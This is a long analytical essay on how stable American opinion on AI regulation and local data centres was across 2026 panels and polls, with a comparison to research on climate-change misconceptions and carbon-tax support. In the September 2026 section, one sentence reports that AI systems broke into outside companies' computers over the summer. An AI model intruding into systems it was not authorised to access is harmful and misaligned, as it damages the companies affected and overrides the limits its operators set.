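Support is 60% both times, but 100 people, a third of the sample, changed sides. If everyone had answered at random, with a 60% chance of saying yes each time, 48% would have switched, so people's answers were more consistent than chance, but not by much. The correlation between the two sets of answers is about 0.31.

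### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best recent evidence on individuals. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, used a random-sample panel to survey 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The same 1,241 people took part in both surveys.

| Question | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Correlation between a person's two answers |
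|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Used AI many times or almost every day in the past month | 38% | 34% | 0.66 |
| Expects AI's impact on the US over ten years to be negative | 42% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Thinks the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | – |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | 0.55 |

The totals for expected impact and regulation changed no more than chance could explain. People's expectations about AI's impact were about as steady as their reports of how often they used AI, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.66 respectively.

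Jenke and King's experiments offer another benchmark. If 23% of people switch between two equally popular options within minutes, the correlation between their first and second answers is 1 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.54. Annenberg's respondents were at least as consistent after four months. Much of the change in their answers is therefore probably noise.

The comparison makes these preferences look a little more stable than they are, because scales with more steps tend to produce higher correlations than two-way choices do. The 0.64 figure also leaves out about 150 people, presumably because they were unsure at least once, and they are the most likely to have no real opinion.

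Annenberg's report includes no correlation for the regulation question, which matters most for policy. The totals only loosely limit how many people could have given the same answer twice. If 65% said "too little" the first time and 68% the second, then anywhere from 33% to 65% said it both times. If people had answered at random in those proportions, about 44% would have said it both times.

Respondents were probably not purely guessing, though, because their answers to this question varied with their expectations about AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Guessing would have produced similar figures in both groups.

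### Why opinion on data centres moved

Among people who took part twice, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points (±3.6). If people had switched answers at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out. Opposition also rose by 12 points among Democrats, 15 among Republicans and 16 among people aged 65 and over.

People may well have changed their answers in response to events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that by August, protesters were rallying against data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. Someone who learned from the protests what a data centre might do to their electricity bill had a good reason to change their answer, so that change doesn't count as failing the stability test.

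Opposition to local data centres also seems to have had little to do with fear of AI. In the summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre, nearly the same as the 64% of non-users who did.

The opposition seems to have lasted into the autumn. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and even more opposed them in their own communities.

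So the general demand for regulation stayed the same while opinion on a specific project shifted by 12 points in four months. A legislator can probably rely on most Americans continuing to want more regulation of AI, but that majority may not support a particular bill by the time it comes to a vote.

### Longer trends and the change among young adults

Two longer survey series show different trends. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, tracks a Pew question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly changed since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that attitudes improved until 2025 and then worsened.

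| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: AI does more harm than good | Gallup: the same, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 30% |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 27% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 47% |

Both can be right, because someone can feel uneasy about AI every year and still change their mind about how much harm it does. Gallup's question also has a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026. A small change of mood could move people into or out of that group.

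The rise among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, is harder to attribute to wording. Turnover in the group can't explain all of it. Two of the group's twelve birth years have been replaced, as people who were 28 or 29 in 2024 left and teenagers turned 18. Even if nobody who left thought AI did more harm and every newcomer did, the figure would have reached only 27 + 100 × 2/12, or about 44%. Unless sampling error made up the difference, some young adults must have changed their minds, and probably a great many did.

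Expected job losses are a likely reason. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Pew Research Center found a similar rise, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

Despite this gloom, young adults' views on regulation are similar to those of older people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of under-30s expected AI's impact to be negative, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. But 74% of the younger group and 70% of the older one thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference well within the margin of error.

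Trends are reliable only when the same pollster repeats the same question. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 52% were concerned that AI could cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) used the same phrase that April and found 46%. This six-point gap is as large as many changes that news reports present as trends.

Reversing a question can have a similar effect. In AIMS, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. If a pollster used the first version one year and the second the next, support would appear to fall from 71% to no more than 63%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

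### September 2026 as a natural test

In September 2026, resignations from AI companies drew public attention to the risk of human extinction. The resignations could be a natural test of whether such warnings change opinion, but only if someone asked the same question shortly before and after them. The main trend surveys came too early. Pew's ended on 28 June and Annenberg's on 19 July, and Semafor was reporting Gallup's results by late July.

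YouGov comes closest. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll of 18–21 September, and its title is consistent with the news having had an effect. YouGov also asked a matching pair of questions further apart in time. In March, 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones (YouGov, 2026). YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) asked the question again on 5 November.

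Neither comparison can isolate the effect of the resignations, because other events could also have changed people's answers. AI systems had broken into outside companies' computers over the summer, and the midterm election campaign was under way in the autumn.

Comparing answers to different poll questions can produce misleading trends. YouGov found 71% saying in May that AI was moving too fast, while AP-NORC found 64% in late September, which would suggest that concern fell after the warnings. ABC News' October poll found 57% calling AI's effects on society bad and 42% calling them good, respectively 10 and 26 points above the negative and positive shares in YouGov's March poll. Both shares were probably higher because ABC News' respondents had to choose a side, while 27% of YouGov's expected equally positive and negative effects.

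Poll results on extinction vary just as widely. In a Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, while ABC News found that only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The three polls came out within about five weeks of one another, so the differences probably come mostly from wording. Any effect of the resignations would have to be very large to be distinguishable from these differences.

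YouGov asked the same question before and after an earlier burst of attention. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 people about AI ending the human race. The next month, AI scientists and company leaders signed their statement on extinction, one of the most widely reported warnings about AI. When YouGov repeated the question in November, 43% were concerned, three points fewer than in April. The open letter calling for a pause had come out just before the April poll, so April wasn't a calm baseline. Still, the polls showed no sign that the statement had left the public more worried six months later.

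### Are the parties moving apart?

Democrats and Republicans differ little on whether to slow AI down or put safety first, but more on how dangerous AI is and whether the government has done enough. The figures on pace come from YouGov (2026).

| Answer | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Feb–Mar | 77% | 53% | 24 |
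| The same (Annenberg) | Jun–Jul | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC News) | October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News) | October | 63% | 47% | 16 |

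The partisan gap on regulation didn't grow between Annenberg's two surveys. Comparing the centre's press releases could give a different result, because the first gives the share of independents who wanted more regulation as 72% and the second as 61%. The full report gives 61% for both surveys, perhaps because it sorts people into parties differently.

Liberals and conservatives have diverged more clearly in their fears. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If fear of extinction leads people to want regulation, the gap in support for regulation should eventually widen too, but four months is too short to see that.

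Polls differ on which party's supporters are turning against data centres faster. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a Politico poll in which hostility had grown faster among Democrats. In Annenberg's surveys, it grew slightly faster among Republicans, though the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance.

Voters also haven't settled on which party to trust on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

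### What a party cue could change

Voters may follow a party cue, which is a signal of where a party or leader stands. President Trump gave a strong one when he called warnings about AI a "hoax", but Republicans don't seem to have followed it very far. ABC News found in October that most of them still saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and eliminating many jobs.

Many people may not yet connect AI with their party. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% weren't sure.

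People divide much more once a question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done better than him on AI regulation. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey. The question compared two politicians, so it can't show whether an endorsement would change anyone's view of a law.

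Researchers could measure that by describing the same law to everyone and randomly varying who is said to back it. If 80% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests when the question named no sponsor, and 55% did when it named Democratic leaders, the cue would have lowered Republican support by 25 percentage points.

A voter with little time may reasonably trust a party that shares their values, especially on a technical subject, so following a cue isn't always incoherent. A better experiment would therefore vary the law as well as its sponsor. If people who say they want strict tests choose weak ones whenever their own party proposes them, the party matters more to them than the danger does. The 2018 experiment with Musk and Hawking suggests that the messenger can matter on AI, but neither man spoke for a party.

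If cues turn out to be powerful, today's bipartisan majorities might not last, because the parties could still take opposite sides, as they have on climate change.

### Preferences after deliberation

Deliberative forums test whether people keep their preferences after learning more and having to explain them to others. Organisers such as Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab survey a cross-section of the public, then give them briefing materials. Participants discuss the subject in small groups and question experts before answering the survey again.

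A change in total support is weak evidence of whether people's preferences have become more coherent. After a weekend of discussion, someone who wanted AI inspections without government spending might accept the cost or give up on the inspections. Either change would make their answers more consistent, but the first would raise support for regulation and the second would lower it. Organisers therefore need to report how each person's answers fit together, as well as the totals.

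The people who attend may also be unusual. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people, half of whom worry a lot about AI. If 30% of the worried accept and 10% of the others do, the forum will have 150 worried people and 50 others, so three-quarters of the room will be worried, compared with half of the public. Weighting can correct for this if the organisers measured worry beforehand, but not for differences they didn't measure, such as how willing people are to change their minds.

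People's answers may change because of the news, or because answering once made them think, as McGuire's students showed. To separate these effects from the forum's, organisers can randomly assign some of the people who accepted the invitation to a control group, which doesn't attend but is surveyed at the same times as the participants. If support for licences rises from 70% to 80% among participants and from 70% to 74% in the control group, the forum added six of the ten points.

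Briefing materials are the hardest part to judge, because participants who know little about AI will take many of their arguments from them. A booklet with five pages on lost medical benefits and one on accidents could easily push participants away from strict rules, even if every sentence in it were true. An AI company or a campaign group that pays for a forum has an interest in that balance. Having experts from both sides review the text reduces the problem, but they may still disagree about how much space extinction deserves. Organisers could measure the briefing's effect by giving each of two versions to a random half of the participants.

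Respondents in the University of Maryland's survey on autonomous weapons also read arguments from both sides, but they did so alone. In a discussion, a confident speaker can sway the whole group, and someone else may point out a flaw not covered in the briefing.

Forums usually hold their second survey while the arguments are still fresh in participants' minds. Testing whether their preferences last would require surveying them again six months later, after they have heard politicians and advertisers argue about the same measures.

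## Climate change: what people misunderstood and whether it affected policy support

Most surveys about AI are only a few years old, but researchers began interviewing Americans about climate change around 1990, soon after it became major news. Others have since tested whether correcting people's mistakes about climate change affects which policies they support.

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared light. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb some of this light, so heat leaves the Earth more slowly. Adding more of these gases makes the planet warmer. Most of the extra carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas. An effective remedy has to cut these emissions or remove the gases from the air.

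### The first interviews

People worried about climate change even when they misunderstood how it worked. In *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994), Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues studied people's understanding of the problem through mental models interviews and some exploratory studies. Participants generally thought global warming was bad and highly likely, and many believed it had already begun, but they tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with damage to the ozone layer.

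In the project's second part, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) wrote a questionnaire based on these beliefs and gave it to two well-educated groups. Even these groups had a poor grasp of the two central facts, that carbon dioxide would be the main cause of any serious warming and that burning fossil fuels is the main source of carbon dioxide. The researchers chose people who were easy to reach, so the results can't show what share of Americans held each belief. But the wider public probably knew no more, since it was less educated on average.

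Kempton's *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* (1990) best shows how the mistakes arose. Kempton and his assistant interviewed 14 people, most of them in a mixed community near Trenton, New Jersey. They found interviewees by ringing doorbells and approaching people in places such as a park and a shopping centre, and about two-thirds of those they asked refused. Apart from two people in a pilot, the interviewees' education ranged from ninth grade to a college degree. Kempton asked what they knew about the greenhouse effect, gave them an explanation about as long as a news magazine article, and then asked what they thought of various policies.

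Ten of the 12 people in the main group had heard of the greenhouse effect, close to the 79% in a national survey, but few connected it with using energy. Kempton argues that they fitted the news into four things they already knew about: the ozone hole, air pollution, trees making oxygen, and ordinary changes in temperature.

### Wrong pictures and wrong remedies

The ozone layer, part of the upper atmosphere, absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. Gases once common in spray cans destroy it. Someone might easily imagine that a hole in this layer heats the planet by letting in more sunshine, and would then sensibly want to ban spray cans.

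This idea was hard to dislodge. One interviewee, John, said at first that he hadn't heard of the greenhouse effect. The interviewers explained it to him, using the term about eight times and mentioning ozone only once, to say that they wouldn't discuss it. Shortly afterwards, John referred to the "ozone effect".

CFCs do trap some heat, so the link people drew between spray cans and global warming had some basis. But American manufacturers had stopped using CFCs in most spray cans by about 1980. Someone who gave up hairspray in 1990 to stop global warming was therefore acting on a different problem, ozone depletion, and on a source of it that the country had already dealt with.

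The second mistake was to treat carbon dioxide as ordinary pollution. Of the nine people who said enough about remedies for Kempton to judge, six drew on what they knew about reducing air pollution. One wanted to find the worst sources and fit them with "an incredibly fine filter". An ordinary filter catches soot but not carbon dioxide, which fuel produces even when it burns cleanly. Other ideas based on the same mistake, such as more public transport, would help with both air pollution and climate change. The harm therefore depends on which anti-pollution measure a person has in mind.

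Some interviewees thought that cutting down forests would leave people without enough oxygen to breathe. Kempton attributes this belief to school lessons about photosynthesis. Plants hold so little carbon that burning all of it would use up far less than 1% of the oxygen in the air. Protecting forests does help the climate, because trees store carbon. These interviewees had therefore reached a useful remedy by false reasoning, like the thermostat users who turned the heat down at night.

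But a right answer reached this way can leave out the most important measure. Kempton criticised the US government for starting a large tree-planting programme while doing nothing about energy. He thought citizens needed some understanding of the causes to keep their leaders honest about such choices.

The third mistake, confusing climate with weather, tended to make people want no remedy. After hearing that the Earth might warm by three to nine degrees Fahrenheit (about two to five degrees Celsius), some thought this didn't sound bad because they were used to larger changes between morning and afternoon. One woman supposed that future generations would get used to the heat. But the forecast was for the average temperature of the whole planet, which was only about nine degrees Fahrenheit lower during the last ice age than it is now.

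People also had odd ideas about what affects the weather. Three blamed rocket launches, and one blamed atomic bomb tests. When the interviewers asked John what could be done about the greenhouse effect, he complained about "shooting those things up there".

Many of Kempton's interviewees said they had already noticed the weather changing. Noticing a danger may make people readier to act on it, but memories of the weather are unreliable. Kempton describes a 1977 survey in an area where rain, thunderstorms and hail had increased over the previous 25 years. Only 11% of residents reported those changes, and the most common answer was that there was less rain, perhaps because the previous summer had been dry. If people support climate policy because of recent weather, their support could easily disappear after a cool summer.

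### What changed by 2009

Public understanding improved between 1992 and 2009. In 2009, Reynolds, Bostrom and Read repeated a 1992 Pittsburgh questionnaire with a similarly well-educated group. The 1992 respondents couldn't tell measures against climate change from actions that help the environment in general. The 2009 group had begun to make this distinction, and they rarely mentioned ozone as a cause of warming. Many still didn't fully appreciate the role of carbon dioxide and fossil fuels.

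A survey the following year seems to contradict this. CleanTechnica's *Americans Have Some Strange Ideas About What Causes Global Warming* (2010) reports that 69% of Americans thought banning aerosol spray cans would reduce warming, and 67% thought reducing toxic waste would. In a test graded like a school exam, 52% of people failed and only 8% earned an A or a B, according to Resilience's *Americans' knowledge of climate change*.

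The difference probably comes mostly from how researchers asked. Reynolds and colleagues counted what people mentioned, while the survey offered reducing the use of spray cans as a possible remedy. A study of 270 people in San Diego used both methods. When participants explained global warming in their own words, 16% attributed it to damage to the atmosphere, such as to its ozone. When they saw a list of possible causes, 74% called ozone depletion a major one.

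Whitmarsh (2009) reports that, when prompted with a list, most people in Britain could also identify power stations, transport and deforestation as contributors to climate change. People who correctly blame fossil fuels are more likely to blame things that sound bad for the environment but have little to do with warming. Someone who ticks every box may be expressing a general dislike of pollution rather than a belief about how each item causes warming.

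When people had to choose the one action that would do the most, 36% chose renewable energy, more than chose any other answer. CleanTechnica attributes the other answers to "wacky notions", which is too harsh, since some of them, such as using less energy, are also reasonable. The 69% therefore doesn't mean that most Americans preferred a ban on spray cans to cutting fossil fuel use.

Fleming (2020) says that air pollution and the ozone hole are still the environmental problems that people most often name as causes of warming. More recently, people have also begun to mention natural variation in the climate more often. Blaming nature is probably a worse mistake for policy, because it gives people little reason to want any restriction. Someone who blames spray cans at least thinks that human behaviour is the problem and that governments can do something about it.

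### The bathtub

People who know that carbon dioxide causes warming can still misjudge the timing. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007), graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to work out how emissions would affect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Most thought the amount could level off while emissions continued to exceed what oceans and plants remove. This is impossible, because the excess stays in the air.

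Carbon dioxide builds up in the air like water in a bathtub, with emissions as the tap and natural removal as the drain. If the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5, the tub gains 5 litres a minute even though the tap's flow stays constant. Turning the tap down to 8 litres a minute only slows the gain to 3. The water stops rising when the tap is down to 5 litres a minute, half its original flow.

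The next table compares what happens over 20 minutes with what a person would expect if they thought the water level rose and fell with the flow from the tap.

| Plan | Expected after 20 minutes | Actual after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tap at 10 | 100 litres | 200 litres |
| Turn it down to 8 now | 80 litres | 160 litres |
| Turn it down to 5 now | 50 litres | 100 litres |
| Wait 10 minutes, then turn it down to 5 | 50 litres | 150 litres |

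Someone who expects the results in the middle column can sensibly say that the world should wait until climate change does serious damage and then cut emissions, because atmospheric carbon dioxide would fall as soon as emissions did. In the actual tub, waiting ten minutes adds 50 litres. Even with the tap fully off, the water would then take another ten minutes to drain back to 100 litres.

Oceans and plants, the real drain, take up somewhat more carbon dioxide as the amount in the air grows. The students' answers are still wrong, because the level rises whenever more goes in than comes out. Temperature also lags behind the carbon dioxide level, so past emissions will do more damage than people see today.

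Sterman and Booth Sweeney think this mistake explains why most Americans told pollsters that climate change was a serious risk but that large cuts in emissions could wait. If so, their views would be consistent, given a false belief about how the atmosphere works. The study shows that the mistake is common even among people with plenty of mathematical training, but not that correcting it would make them want faster action. Someone who understands how emissions build up in the atmosphere may still prefer to wait, for example because they expect clean energy to get cheaper.

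### Teaching people how warming works

The obvious way to find out whether understanding climate change matters is to teach people about it. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) reports seven studies. In the first, conducted in San Diego, none of the 270 participants correctly described how greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, and the median score for understanding the mechanism was 0 out of 3. Yet 80% accepted that global warming was happening. Most of them must have reached that view without understanding the mechanism, perhaps by trusting scientists or the news.

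People who understood more about how global warming works were somewhat more likely to accept that it is real. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in understanding account for about 5% of the differences in acceptance. Those who accepted warming were more likely to favour the policies that scientists support, even if they had no idea how warming works. On this evidence, accepting that warming is real matters more for policy views than understanding how it works.

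In later experiments, people learned a lot from a 400-word explanation of the mechanism of global warming, which took less than two minutes to read. Among 80 psychology students who read it online, average knowledge rose from 3.8 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 9, and was still 6.3 about four days later. Their acceptance of global warming rose much less, from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9, and was 6.44 at the later test.

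Ranney and Clark also report each gain as a share of the most that people's scores could have risen. In the four experiments that taught the mechanism, knowledge typically rose by about 41% of that maximum and acceptance by 11% to 15%. The longest follow-up was with 63 high school students, who had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism. They knew more afterwards and expressed slightly stronger intentions to protect the environment, and some of both gains remained after 34 days. There was no untaught group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the change came from answering the same questions again.

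Ranney and Clark suggest that teaching people the mechanism of climate change could affect policy by changing the outcome of close elections. However, their results on this teaching cover knowledge, acceptance, concern and intentions, not support for particular laws.

The clearest effect on a public choice came from an experiment with misleading facts. Ranney and Clark showed students accurate but carefully selected statistics that made warming look doubtful, such as a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975. Students who saw two such statistics became less accepting of warming (from 6.5 to 6.2) and gave climate goals lower funding priority relative to other United Nations goals. This shows that information can affect spending priorities, at least within one session, but the group had only about 45 students.

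### Why knowledgeable people can disagree more

If ignorance were the main obstacle, people who know more science should worry more about the climate. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* with a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Respondents answered mathematical word problems and basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. They also rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

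People with better scores were very slightly less worried. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science questions and −0.09 for mathematics. People's values made a far larger difference. The researchers compared two groups:

- Hierarchical individualists respect social rank and dislike interference in people's decisions. They rated the risk at 3.15 on average.
- Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and think that society should look after its members. They rated it at 7.4.

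People who knew more science and mathematics were a little more worried about climate change if they were egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and a little less worried if they were individualists (−0.12). So the two groups were furthest apart among their best-informed members. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

Their explanation is that people have a personal interest in agreeing with their friends. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose his colleagues' respect, while his opinion has no measurable effect on the climate. Being good with evidence helps him find reasons for the view that keeps him on good terms with them. If the whole country does this, everyone is worse off, because voters fail to agree on facts they all need.

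The theory is plausible, but this survey is a weak test of it. The stronger of the two correlations within the groups, −0.12, accounts for only about 1.4% of the differences between people. The gap of more than four points between the groups matters much more than its widening. The survey also didn't change anyone's knowledge, so people who like science might differ from others in another way that affects their views. Kahan and colleagues measured perceived risk, so the study doesn't show that scientific knowledge divides people over particular climate laws.

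Ranney and Clark reasonably object that knowing about electrons isn't the same as knowing how warming works. Hardly anyone knows the mechanism, so surveys include too few people who understand it to show what effect that understanding has. They also found no sign in their experiments that conservatives reacted differently from liberals. In one experiment with 38 online workers, the correlation between conservatism and change in acceptance of global warming was −0.03.

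That isn't strong evidence either. With only 38 people, the margin of error is about 0.33 in each direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between liberals and conservatives. Both teams may be right about what they measured. A short, neutral text can move people of all politics slightly in the same direction, but in ordinary life people choose what to read and whom to discuss it with. Kahan and colleagues recommend communicating through messengers from different communities and presenting solutions in ways that don't threaten any group's values.

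### Telling people that scientists agree

At least 97% of scientific papers that take a position agree that humans are changing the climate, but the public often thinks scientists are more divided. Correcting this takes one sentence, so it is much easier than teaching people about infrared light. Cook (2016), in *Closing the Consensus Gap*, calls perceived agreement among scientists a "gateway belief" because he thinks it influences other attitudes, including support for climate policy.

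There is good evidence for the first part of this chain, that perceived scientific consensus affects beliefs about climate change. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018) describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63% did. Participants' beliefs shifted with the level of agreement they perceived.

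*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the largest international test, also measured policy support. It assigned 10,527 people, recruited online, to three groups. The first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second read this and also that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. The third read an unrelated message.

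The table shows the effect of the 97% message in standard deviations. The last column converts this into a rank, which is how many out of 100 people in the control group the average reader of the message would outscore. If the message had no effect, the rank would be 50.

| What the researchers measured | Effect, in standard deviations | People in the control group below the average reader, out of 100 |
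|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 |

The message clearly corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement, but it changed their own beliefs only slightly and their support for action hardly at all. The margin of error for the effect on support ran from −0.03 to 0.08, so the effect could be zero. Adding that 88% of scientists see a crisis made no further difference to worry or support. Većkalov and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. One of them found that messages about climate change had no effect on support for public action, though some individual studies, mostly American, have found an effect.

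The gateway idea could still be right. If each step passed on a fifth of the change before it, a shift of 0.47 in perceived agreement would become about 0.09 in belief and then about 0.02 in policy support, which is close to the actual results. The one-fifth figure is invented, but it shows that each step can have a real effect while the final effect is too small to matter much in an election.

The sample may also have hidden some of the effect. About 68% of participants had a university degree, and they underestimated the scientific agreement by only 12 points on average. People with worse information might have changed more. The message had a larger effect on people who hadn't heard it before. It also changed estimates of agreement more among people who distrusted climate scientists, and seems to have had a slightly larger effect among people on the right, mainly because both groups started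 with lower estimates. This is decent evidence that telling people about the consensus doesn't usually backfire.

### Where the effects stop

The experiments above taught different things, but their effects shrink in a similar way. A dash means the article gives no experimental result.

| What people learned | Effect on knowledge | Effect on belief or concern | Effect on policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
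| How warming works (Ranney and Clark) | Large | Small | – |
| Misleading statistics (Ranney and Clark) | Less confidence in their own knowledge | Small fall in acceptance | Lower priority for climate funding |
| That 97% of scientists agree (Većkalov and colleagues) | Fairly large | Very small | None detected |

This may be partly because a person can accept that fossil fuels are warming the planet and still doubt that a fuel tax would do much about it.

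Beliefs about remedies don't fully explain policy support, however. Rosentrater, Sælensminde and colleagues (2012), in *Efficacy Trade-Offs in Individuals' Support for Climate Change Policies*, found a gap between what people thought would work and what they would vote for. Most respondents favoured policies that were good for the environment in general and caused them no hardship, even though such policies would at best have an indirect effect on climate change. Confusion could explain a preference for general environmental measures in 1990, but these respondents preferred them despite seeing direct action as effective.

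Rosentrater and colleagues suggest that people felt distant from the problem. They may also have disliked what the effective policies would cost them. In either case, teaching them more about the greenhouse effect would probably not change their votes.

Explaining the policy itself looks more promising. *Fighting Climate Change* surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that videos explaining how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only showed the effects of climate change did not.

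## Climate policy: costs, parties and votes compared with the AI case

Several governments have charged people for carbon emissions, and voters in Switzerland and Washington State have voted on such charges. Climate policy therefore shows what happens to support once a measure costs people money and meets organised opposition, both of which AI policy has hardly faced so far.

### From concern to particular policies

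*Fighting Climate Change* surveyed people in 20 countries, and at least 73% of respondents in each said their country should take measures against climate change. Support for particular measures was lower and varied widely between them.

| Measure | Support in 12 high-income countries | Support in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The country should fight climate change | 82% | 73% |
| Subsidies for low-carbon technology | 67% | 59% |
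| Public investment in green infrastructure | 58% | 52% |
| Ban on combustion-engine cars | 43% | 42% |
| Carbon tax, with the money paid back in cash | 37% | 34% |

About a third of respondents neither supported nor opposed a typical policy, so the low support figures don't mean that everyone else was opposed. Most policies had majority support among those who took a side. AI polls have a similar middle group, which seems to lean towards leaving AI alone when pollsters make it choose.

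Support for a carbon tax depended heavily on how the government would use the revenue. In the high-income countries, 38% supported the tax if every household got an equal payment, 54% if the poorest households got the cash, and 63% if the money paid for environmental infrastructure. A person can consistently support one of these versions and oppose another. But a politician who asks only about "a carbon tax" won't learn which version voters would accept, just as a question about banning advanced AI means little unless it states the alternative.

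### Does it work, and who pays?

People were more likely to support the main climate policies if they thought the policies would cut emissions and pollution, if they didn't expect their own household to lose, and if they didn't expect poor people to lose. Beliefs about effectiveness accounted for 24% of the differences in support, expected losses to one's own household for 15%, and expected losses to the poor for 8%. Worry about climate change accounted for only 4%, and knowing that it is real and caused by humans for 2%.

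One objection is that people who dislike a policy will also call it useless. To check this, the researchers surveyed another 1,000 Americans and paid some of them for correct answers about climate change and the policies. The payments didn't weaken the link between beliefs and support, as they should have if people had been giving answers they didn't believe. This test can't identify people who sincerely believe whatever suits them.

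Many of these beliefs were wrong, especially about the carbon tax with equal cash payments. If such a tax costs a rich household $600 a year and a poor one $200, and each gets back the average of $400, the poor household gains $200 and the rich one loses $200. Yet in high-income countries only 22% thought low earners would gain from the policy, while 33% thought high earners would gain.

A five-minute video about how the policies work, including what the tax would add to the price of petrol, corrected some of this. Across the 20 countries, the share who thought low earners would gain from the tax rose from 30% to 47%. Support for the tax rose in every country except Mexico. In Germany, where only 27% had supported it, support rose by about 15 points.

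A shorter video about heatwaves, fires and floods did little to increase support for climate policy, but it made people more willing to sign a petition and donate to a reforestation project. As in Roniger's experiment on AI, campaigners who only make people more afraid may be trying to change the wrong belief.

The video raised support for closely related measures, such as a tax on flying, but not for insulating buildings. That makes it less likely that people were just trying to please the researchers. But people gave their answers in the same session as the video, so the gains may not have lasted.

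### Other reasons and other messages

Some campaigners have tried giving people a different reason to support the same policy. *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested this approach in two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Some participants read the usual argument, that climate policy reduces the risks of climate change. Others read that climate policy would help the economy, strengthen communities or improve health.

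None of the alternative framings made a reliable difference, even among people who doubted that climate change was serious. Bernauer and McGrath think this is because people had already heard so many competing claims that one more paragraph had little effect. They also suspect that researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect, which would make framing look more powerful than it is. They accept that better texts or pictures might have worked.

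A much larger study also found small effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts had proposed all 11 because earlier research suggested that they worked. The most effective one for policy support, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, raised average support by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

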